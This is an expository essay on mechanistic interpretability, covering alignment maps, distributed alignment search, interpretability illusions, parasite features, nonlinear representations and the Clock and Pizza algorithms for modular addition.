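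Chalmers also suggests, without working out the details, that each step of the algorithm should correspond to one uniform causal mechanism rather than a patchwork of separate ones. The map for AND breaks this rule because it assigns twelve combinations one by one. But a RevNet used as the map would pass if we asked only whether the map was uniform, because it applies the same layers to every input. We have to ask whether the network's own later layers treat the proposed variable uniformly.

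On this version, M\* fails, since changing B1 alone requires us to replace two mechanisms. But this result depends on what we count as one mechanism. If every neuron has its own mechanism, then the variables that DAS finds by rotation fail too, because changing one of them changes the mechanisms of many neurons. To use naturalness as a limit, we would first have to decide how to divide the network into parts, which is part of what the alignment map was supposed to determine.

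### Can an account of representation?

Another option is to require that the network represent the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard give three conditions for a state to represent a property, such as whether two faces are the same. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property.

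These conditions easily rule out untrained language models. The middle layer carries information about the order of the names, but since the model can't perform the task, it can't be using this information to do so, even if a flexible alignment map achieves a perfect score.

The conditions are harder to apply in trained networks. When a network follows the left-hand algorithm for three pairs, its activations carry information about "E1 or E3", and with a RevNet we can apparently change this variable and get the answer that the right-hand algorithm predicts. If that counts as evidence that the network uses the variable, the network represents the variables of both algorithms. To show that it uses only one set, we need evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed map.

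Misrepresentation raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a network almost always follows the three-gate circuit but treats one pair of different items as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair, but another algorithm, whose version of B2 includes the same exception, fits the network perfectly. Under that description, the network has made no mistake about B2. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we prefer some less accurate descriptions, perhaps because they are simpler or because a larger system treats the exception as an error and corrects it.

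They also mention a view on which we may attribute a representation to a system only if the representation plays a central part in how the system generalises. They find this sensible when our aim is to predict unseen cases. But this view can't independently limit alignment maps, because we would again have to say which new cases count and show that the network, rather than the map, handles them.

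## Does restricting the alignment map solve the problem?

If allowing every alignment map lets almost any network implement almost any algorithm, one possible remedy is to allow fewer maps. The strictest rule in common use assigns each variable to a set of neurons, with no re-expression. Looser rules allow rotations, or any invertible linear map. Researchers have found rival or spurious explanations under all of these rules. The rules can also miss variables that a network does store, because some networks store variables in ways that no linear map can separate.

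### Sets of neurons

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough that they could check candidate explanations one by one. Their XOR network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They searched it for explanations in two ways.

The first search found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of neurons and connections that still compute XOR without error when everything else is deleted. A reading of a circuit treats each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a threshold, with activations above it counting as 1 and those below it as 0. A reading passes if the gates agree with the activations on ordinary inputs. The circuits had about 536 passing readings each on average, or 45,543 in total. The second search started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 mappings between an algorithm's variables and neurons that passed every interchange intervention on those variables.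 Both algorithms had such mappings.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, as one would expect if this leaves it less spare capacity, but adding gates beyond about four lowered them no further. Using a larger network doesn't obviously help either. In one that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

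These numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because many of the rival readings barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 gate readings for one circuit in another XOR network. In half of them, one first-layer neuron is NAND ("the inputs are not both true") and another is NOR ("neither input is true"). In the other half, the two are swapped. Both readings are possible because each neuron's activation falls as the number of true inputs rises from zero to two, which gives it three levels, and we can put the threshold in either of the two gaps. Both neurons in effect encode the number of true inputs, and both readings are coarser descriptions of that number.

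Other readings differ only on combinations of values that no input produces. In one, a second-layer neuron computes "NAND or NOR", and in another it computes just NAND. NAND is true whenever NOR is true, so the two readings agree on every input. An intervention that set NAND to 0 and NOR to 1 would separate them, but the circuit search never intervenes.

Interchange interventions leave fewer candidate algorithms. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four had a perfect mapping in that network. One means "at least one input is true, and not both", and another means "it is not the case that both are true or neither is". These two use the same neurons, and a logician would call them the same formula rewritten. The other two add a redundant check. So the network may well have a single method that fits several descriptions, but it would be unsafe to assume the same for harder tasks, which have more ways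 to get the right answer.

Sometimes the problem comes from the inputs. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model whose two inputs are always equal and whose output depends on only one of them. A valid causal abstraction can attribute the output to the other input, and it will then predict the wrong output when the two inputs differ. One commenter suggests adding the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation. The author replies that this would correct the predictions without making the explanation a good one.

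### Rotations and the interpretability illusion

Assigning variables to neurons fails for networks with distributed encodings, such as the AND network that rotates its inputs by 20 degrees. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore allows rotations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this can lead to what they call an interpretability illusion, in which an intervention has the predicted effect but by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

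We can draw their example in a plane. One neuron, h₁, holds the input x, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it doesn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. Another neuron, h₂, has an outgoing weight of 2 but is 0 on every ordinary input, which makes it dormant. For x = 1 the network is at the point (1, 0), and for x = 5 it is at (5, 0). Suppose x = 1 is the base and x = 5 is the source, and we patch along the diagonal, copying the source's position along it and keeping the base's position at right angles to it. The gap between the points is (4, 0), of which (2, 2) lies along the diagonal, so the patched point is (3, 2).

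The dormant neuron is now active and adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output. The network also has a third neuron, h₃, which holds x and has an outgoing weight of 1, so the full output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃.

In an ordinary run, the output is x, and all of it comes from h₃. After the patch, the output is 4 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the input were 5. The diagonal passes every interchange intervention for x, although neither of its two neurons contributes to the output in an ordinary run.

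In this small network, however, the distinction between the diagonal and h₃ is arbitrary, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. The hidden layer has no ReLU, so we can rotate it and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing what the network does. One such rotation makes the diagonal a single neuron. The hidden values become (1.22x, 0, 0.71x) and the outgoing weights (0, 1.73, 1.41). The third neuron, which is the old diagonal, now carries the signal, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. If a claim should be invariant to weight-space symmetries, neither description is the right one.

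Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 for the variable that records the order of the names in indirect object identification. An earlier study had found that attention heads write this information to the residual stream, where later heads read it. The MLP layer in between (a block of ordinary neurons) seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless ran DAS on both the MLP layer and the residual stream, and measured how much of GPT-2's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that GPT-2 came to prefer the other name on average, as intended.

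| What the patch copies | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, patching a single direction has a large effect, while patching the whole vector does not shift the output as intended, as one would expect of an illusion. An illusion could also easily arise here because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity do not affect the stream. After replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect. In the residual stream, all three patches work about equally well, so Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as genuine.

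### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, the developers of DAS (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that a good representation will usually have a disconnected part. A network's activations vary with its inputs, and nothing keeps that variation out of the directions that the next layer ignores. Wu and colleagues apply the test in the last row of the table to the toy network's supposedly faithful neuron, h₃. The part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching x = 5 into x = 1 with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ would also count as an illusion.

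That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test patches along the line through the vector, so we should first rescale it to length 1, which makes the output 5. But in the toy network, the readable part of the diagonal lies on the same line, so the diagonal passes as well. With the shorter vectors, the diagonal even does better than h₃, at 2.6 against 1.8. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't pick out the faithful direction in this example. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the next weight matrix reads 768 directions instead of one.

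Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they take this as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch could remove half of a model's preference by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of worry in their original paper, arguing that GPT-2 spreads the signal over several components and that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

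A second experiment seems weaker. It used DAS to change the model's answer about the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, but it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues object, the algorithm is then just "return the source's answer", which any model that answers the question will fit.

The −8% effect of copying the whole MLP layer is the most persuasive evidence for the illusion, because it doesn't require us to split a direction into parts. If the layer carried the order of the names in an ordinary run, copying it from a sentence with the other order should push GPT-2 towards the other name. The layer could instead hold two copies of the variable whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible, since their results suggest that most MLP layers between two communicating components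 would need such a pair. An engineer who only wants to steer GPT-2 can still use the direction.

### States that no input produces

The patched point (3, 2) contains a value of h₂ that never occurs in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such activations divergent and shows that they are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The same happens for nearly any other shape if we try enough combinations, except for a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found divergence in practice with DAS and two other common methods.

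Divergence is harmless if nothing downstream depends on it. If a layer's output is the same for h + v as for h, adding v can't mislead us about that output, although it might mislead us about what individual weights contribute. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway that gives the predicted answer, or when it changes behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether divergence does harm also depends on the claim, since the patch to h₂ undermines the claim that we have found how the network normally produces the output, but not the claim that we can control it.

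Their partial remedy adds a penalty during the search to keep patched activations close to ordinary ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced divergence without making the interventions less accurate. The penalty can't distinguish harmless divergence from pernicious divergence, so it suppresses both.

Distance from ordinary activations turns out to be a poor warning sign. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions relied on them. Each planted unit computes

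a = ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a direction, and b is slightly larger than u·x ever gets on the test sentences. The units therefore stay at zero until an intervention pushes the network past b. If a successful intervention fails once the planted units are off, it succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen scored each warning sign by how often it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a legitimate one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, meaning the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to ordinary activations than the legitimate ones were. Another test reruns the intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00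 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, so that case remains largely unsolved.

DAS is good at finding such pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted units that drove neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on those units. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on one task, but only when they barred DAS from the direction that carried the variable. The low figures are reassuring, though this check would miss hidden pathways that keep every neuron in range.

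### Parasite features

A false match can occur without a dormant direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes. The discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it, and the steering direction changes the output when we push activations along it.

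The leading example is a rule that uses a singular verb if the subject is masculine and a plural verb if it is feminine. No competent speaker follows this rule, and a language model will continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose that one direction, d, is −1 for men and +1 for women, and that another, s, controls the verb. The model predicts "are" if s is above 0.5 and "is" if s is below −0.5. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 in both sentences. In (d, s) coordinates, the man's sentence is at (−1, −1) and the woman's is at (1, −1).

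The alignment map that sends (d, s) to (d, s − d) is linear and invertible. It moves the man's sentence to (−1, 0) and the woman's to (1, −2). To "change the man's gender", we copy the first coordinate from the woman's sentence and keep the second, which gives (1, 0). Mapping this back gives d = 1 and s = 1, so the model predicts "are". Because the intervention keeps s − d fixed, raising d by 2 also raises s by 2. If we instead copy the man's first coordinate into the woman's sentence, s falls to −3 and the model predicts "is". Under this map, the model's choice of verb thus seems to depend on gender.

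For any invertible linear map, an intervention on one coordinate has the form

h_new = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the direction from which the intervention reads and w is the direction in which it writes. The map must satisfy r·w = 1, but r and w can otherwise differ. Here r is the gender direction, and w is the gender direction plus λ times the verb direction, with λ = 1. The theorem requires a value of λ that is large enough to carry an activation across the verb threshold when we switch gender, and small enough that swapping two subjects of the same gender doesn't. If d and s are perpendicular, such a value exists when

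(s_max + t) / 2δ < gap / spread.

In this condition, s_max is the largest size of s on ordinary inputs, t is the verb threshold, and each gender lies at least δ from zero. The gap is the smallest distance of any ordinary input from a verb threshold, and the spread is the variation in d within a gender. In our example, λ must exceed about 0.75 and has no upper limit, because all subjects of one gender have the same d.

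The proof also requires the network to already give the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, but the theorem doesn't state this assumption. If we patch the woman's sentence with itself, any map leaves the activations unchanged, so the model still predicts "is" where the rule requires "are". No map therefore makes the model implement the gender rule in the strict sense. The experiments use a more lenient standard, which counts a patch between two subjects of the same gender as successful if it changes nothing. The omission doesn't matter for tasks the network performs correctly, which are the ones analysts usually study.

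Restricting the map to rotations reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction, so the intervention can't amplify what it reads, and s can move by at most half the difference in d. In our example, s rises from −1 to 0, short of the threshold. If the genders were at −2 and +2 instead, s would reach 1 and the rotation would succeed. Sutter and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for rotations that assumes this wider separation and a limit on how much s varies within each gender.

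### From verbs to the carry digit

To see whether such maps turn up in practice, Sutter and colleagues tested a class only slightly larger than rotations. These maps rotate the activations and then apply an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, gender strongly controlled the verb under these maps, and rotations alone were less consistent. In Qwen2-1.5B, the maps shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs about 17-fold at the best layer, compared with 8-fold for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well as the larger class, at about 12-fold, so restricting the class to rotations would not have prevented the error there.

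The second case is an explanation that researchers had proposed, whereas nobody would seriously propose the gender rule. When we add 27 and 64, the last digits sum to 11, so we carry a one and get 91. If an algorithm stores the carry in a variable, setting that variable to 0 should give 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right. Rotations had failed to reveal the carry variable in the model, but Sutter and colleagues used a slightly larger class of maps and could accurately control the tens digit in several layers.

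They offer two reasons to think the success is spurious. They deleted the two-dimensional subspace the map had found, and accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. So the subspace matters very little for addition, unless the network compensates for its loss, which they accept is possible. They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and every amount worked at least 96.6% of the time. If the same method can find a carry that adds 7, finding one that adds 10 is weak evidence that the network does arithmetic this way.

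Sutter and colleagues moved randomly chosen inputs to each point of the two-dimensional subspace and plotted how the output changed. In the two parasitic cases, ordinary inputs formed two clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and the output changed along the other diagonal. When they trained the same kind of map on ordinary agreement, in which "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are", each cluster lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

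They emphasise that the two diagonals are perpendicular in the parasitic cases. This alone is poor evidence if we ignore linear maps, since stretching the plane changes the angle. The location of the clusters is better evidence because it survives any one-to-one relabelling of the plane. It also suggests a simple check, copying both coordinates from the source instead of one. In our example, that moves the man's sentence to (1, −1), where the model still predicts "is". Copying the whole MLP layer in GPT-2 exposed the interpretability illusion in the same way.

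Parasite features are harder to detect than the earlier illusions. The network may use the discriminative direction for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she", and ordinary plural subjects may activate the steering direction. A patched activation can then be close to activations the network often produces on other inputs, so measuring its distance from normal activations would not reveal the problem.

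### Do networks store variables linearly?

Restricting the alignment map to linear maps makes most sense if networks store variables along directions or in linear subspaces. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. If it is false, linear maps will miss variables that a network uses.

Othello-GPT is often cited in favour of restricting alignment maps to linear ones. Linear probes read its board far better as "mine" and "theirs" than as black and white, because the direction for colour reverses after every move and the direction for ownership does not. *Emergent linear representations in world models of self-supervised sequence models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) made this change of variables and also found that adding vectors to the activations changed the moves that the network predicted. An analyst who insisted on both linear maps and the variables "black" and "white"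 would have rejected a true claim that the network tracks the board, and the right correction was to change the variable. However, someone who is free to redefine the variables after each failure can protect a hypothesis for a long time. The change was justified here because the new variable supported interventions as well as probes.

Theory gives some reason to expect linear codes, but not perfect ones. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study objects with a shape and a colour. They compare the direction from red circles to red squares with the direction from blue circles to blue squares, and measure the cosine α of the angle between them. If α is 1, shape has the same direction for both colours. For a two-layer linear network under simplifying assumptions, they prove that training ends at

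α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the targets. If the targets simply name the shape and the colour, ν_y is 0 and α is 1. If both ratios are 1/4, α is only 0.6. An image network that they trained also levelled off well below 1. They prove, too, that applying ReLU makes the directions less parallel than they were just before it, and they find signs of this in the language model Gemma 4. On this account, how linear a code is depends on the task and on where in the layer we look.

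Some networks use codes that are not linear. In *Recurrent neural networks learn to store and generate sequences using non-linear representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat what they had read. The networks stored each position at a different scale instead of in a different direction, which is called an onion code. In a simplified version, we could store the digits 3, 1 and 4 as the number 3 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 3.14. To read the 1, we must first subtract the 3. No rotation separates the three digits, because they all lie along one line, so DAS would miss variables that the network stores and uses.

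Circular features are a milder exception. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If day k is at

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7),

no single direction gives the order of the days, since Sunday is next to Monday. But the circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate, so DAS can still swap one day for another if we give the variable two coordinates. Circular features therefore count against the idea that every variable has one direction, and leave open the weaker idea that every variable has its own linear subspace.

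Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear codes is growing. They cite, among other work, a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, who report that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition. If so, we can't infer that a network computes with a concept in a circle just because it arranges the concept in a circle.

The carry digit shows why it is hard to settle on one class of maps. A search over rotations didn't locate it in Llama, and a search over a slightly larger class turned up a parasite. But Llama may compute a carry and store it non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues point out, in which case only a more flexible map could locate it. An analyst who tries one will need evidence besides a high score, and could start by checking whether the same kind of map can also locate a carry that adds 7.

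## Do networks that learn modular addition share one algorithm?

Researchers can't yet say how Llama carries a digit when it adds, but they understand small networks that learn modular addition in much more detail. They still disagree about whether these networks all use the same algorithm, largely because they ignore different things when comparing the networks.

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus, as clocks do with 12. Most of the networks below add modulo 59. They learn a vector, or embedding, for each number from 0 to 58, combine the embeddings of the two inputs a and b, and score each possible answer c. The network's answer is the c with the highest score.

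### The Clock and the Pizza

Trained networks often arrange the embeddings in circles. On one circle, the number a sits at

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies and adds up their scores.

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in a trained transformer in 2023, adds the angles wa and wb by multiplying sines and cosines:

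cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

A transformer can multiply in its attention layer, because the inputs affect both the content that the layer moves and the weight that it gives to that content. To score an answer c, the Clock takes the dot product of this result with (cos wc, sin wc), which gives

Clock score = cos w(a + b − c).

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c.

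Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe a second algorithm, which doesn't need to multiply its inputs. The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings. By the formulas for adding sines and cosines, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on. (The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.) The line is at half the angle the network needs, and the midpoint may be on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because

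|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

with an error of at most 0.17. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Subtracting the absolute value of the midpoint's second coordinate from that of its first gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b). Doing the same after turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Trained networks use more terms of this kind, which makes the approximation better. The dot product with (cos wc, sin wc) is then

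Pizza score ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The two formulas differ only in the first factor, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. Suppose the frequency is 1 and the inputs are 10 and 39, which are 29 apart and add up to 49. They are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, and the factor is cos(29π/59), about 0.027. The Clock gives 49 a score of 1 and its neighbour 48 a score of 0.994. The Pizza gives them 0.0266 and 0.0265, so a little noise could reverse the order. The inputs 24 and 25 also add up to 49, but their factor is 0.999, so the Pizza separates 49 from 48 almost as well as the Clock does. A second circle can make up for a small factor on the first, since at frequency 2 the factor for 10 and 39 is 0.999.

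### One frequency relabelled as another

A circle with frequency 17 looks different from one with frequency 1, because the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52 instead of 1 and 58. But if we relabel each number a as 17a modulo 59, then 7 becomes 119, which is 1 modulo 59, and the numbers go round the circle in order. Every number from 1 to 58 is a unit modulo 59, meaning we can undo multiplication by it, so we can turn any frequency into frequency 1 this way.

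This relabelling preserves addition, because 17(a + b) = 17a + 17b, and it doesn't change whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. It is therefore much safer to ignore than relabelling by discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition.

When a network has several circles, relabelling the whole network is not equivalent to relabelling each circle separately. One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Relabelling its inputs and outputs by 17 turns these into 1, 21 and 13, whereas relabelling each circle separately could turn all three into 1. Similarly, no single relabelling turns a network with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 into one with frequencies 1, 2 and 4. An analyst who relabels each circle separately treats these two networks as the same, and so uses a larger equivalence class than the symmetry of addition provides.

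### The 2023 case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that both added perfectly. Model A's attention gave every token the same weight, while Model B had ordinary trained attention. The researchers used two measures to tell the models' algorithms apart.

The first measure, gradient symmetricity, is high if the same small change to either input's embedding affects a score in the same way. In a Pizza it always does, because the score depends only on the average of the embeddings. In a Clock, the two effects differ in direction by the angle w(a − b), so their similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs of inputs. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is low if the distance between the inputs largely determines the score of the correct answer, as it does in a Pizza with one circle.

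| | Model A, uniform attention | Model B, trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also kept only one circle at a time in Model A's embeddings and compared the model's scores with both formulas. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Model A is clearly not a Clock. The evidence that Model B is a Clock is weaker, because its gradient symmetricity is 33% and a pure Clock's would be near zero.

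Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with mixtures of the two kinds of attention. As the share of trained attention rose, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like measurements, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because a network can use the Clock algorithm on some circles and the Pizza algorithm on others. The two algorithms don't cover every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings by the paper's criterion, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others had embeddings along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

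This comparison ignores frequencies and most details of the circuit. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by the extra factor in its scores, not by the steps that produce them. They prove that the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) appears in any weighted sum of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats a and b alike. Any network that starts by adding the embeddings therefore has this factor in the sum.

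What it does next can hide the factor, however. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, trained 151 transformers with uniform attention, the kind that should learn the Pizza. They found that the ReLU layer doubles the angle by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos w(a + b − c), with φ from −π to π.

Each neuron has its own φ and acts as one rectangle in a sum that approximates the integral. In the network studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. Yet the Clock formula fitted this network's scores better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86.

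The reason is that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave adds a multiple of −cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c) to the score, which raises the right answer's score when the inputs are nearly opposite and the Pizza is weak. If the multiple is 0.42, the total factor on cos w(a + b − c) varies only between 0.42 and 0.72, instead of between 0 and 1. This network would count as a Clock under a definition based on output scores, but as a Pizza under one based on its steps.

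### The case for one abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more general algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem splits a large modulus into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, we can find a sum modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. If these are 3 and 10, the sum must be 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 has both remainders. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, here the set of numbers that share that remainder, and the answer is the number in both cosets.

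A neuron can respond to a coset if its wave repeats before completing the full range of the modulus. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder modulo 6. Modulo 59, no wave repeats early because 59 is prime. A neuron with frequency 17 instead responds to numbers that are close together on its circle, such as 0, 7, 14 and 21. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency locates the answer only roughly, but adding the evidence from several frequencies identifies it.

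They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If the network picks m frequencies at random and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1), where n is the modulus,

then with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for modulus 59, and eight for modulus 5,900. The proof assumes that each frequency contributes cos w(a + b − c), as in the Clock, so it leaves out the factor that distinguishes the Pizza.

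To test the theory, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with both kinds of attention, as well as networks without attention, with one to four layers. Neurons in the first layer almost always had the form

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).

Replacing neurons with fitted waves left the networks fully accurate over a wide range of training settings, though later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which is perhaps the best evidence that the theorem is more than an analogy. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings don't fit the logarithmic rule, because they use every available frequency (29 when the modulus is 59).

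The theory ignores which frequencies a network learns and how its weights combine the inputs. McCracken and colleagues compare this to ignoring whether a program that searches a graph stores its data in a queue or a linked list. Ignoring these differences is reasonable when explaining why a handful of frequencies is enough, but it doesn't answer Zhong and colleagues, whose two algorithms differ in how they combine the inputs. The definition of an approximate coset also excludes little by itself, because it allows one as large as the whole circle. The theory's testable claims are about the waves and the small number of frequencies.

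### The shape of a whole group of neurons

In December 2025, several of the same researchers went further, arguing in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) that the networks with trained attention don't use the Clock.

They record the input to each first-layer neuron, just before the ReLU, for all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. They then study all the neurons with the same main frequency together, so that each pair of numbers becomes one point in a cloud. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the same angle φ in every neuron, we can write each neuron's input as

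cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

Every neuron then mixes the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and the cloud is a flat disc. If φ₁ and φ₂ vary independently, the neurons mix four quantities (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb), and the cloud is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A Clock would instead produce a circle, because the attention layer would already have added the angles.

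Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the group they examined, and the point cloud was a disc. A network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side produced a torus.

They checked this in more networks by finding the pair (a, b) that activates each neuron most strongly. If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, this pair has a = b. According to the appendix, they trained 703 one-hidden-layer networks of each of four architectures, though the main text seems to give 703 as the total. With either kind of attention, most neurons peaked at or near a = b. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of attention were 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the side-by-side networks.

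For deeper networks, they used topology, which ignores any continuous deformation that doesn't tear or glue. Betti numbers count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. Across 100 random starts per model, both kinds of attention mostly gave discs in the first layer, then discs or circles in later ones. The method can miss a small hole, so some of the later discs may be rings.

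This is strong evidence against the original description of Model B, but the claim that all these networks implement the same algorithm needs more support. That claim relies partly on the fact that adding coordinates projects the torus onto the disc. The projection can't be reversed, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are different points on the torus but the same point on the disc. So "is a projection of" isn't symmetric and can't be an equivalence relation.

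The shape of the cloud also describes only ordinary activations, while gradient symmetricity measures how the network responds to changes. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity over all triples of inputs and answers, the two kinds of attention differed by 0.77 on the same scale, which they describe in their table as a very strong difference. They also found that some first-layer neurons in networks with trained attention carry a wave in a + b, as a Clock's would. Most plausibly, these networks mainly average the embeddings, as the Pizza does, and use attention for limited multiplication.

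The table separates the two algorithms as written above from the networks that researchers labelled with their names.

| What the comparison ignores | Clock and Pizza as written | Networks with trained and uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the answer | same | same |
| A positive factor on all the scores for an input pair | same | untested |
| Frequencies | different | different on the 2023 measures |
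| How neurons find their approximate cosets | same | same |
| Invertible linear maps of a first-layer group | different (circle, disc) | same in the published pair |
| Continuous deformations of that group | different | mostly the same |
| All one-to-one relabellings of that group's values | different | untested |

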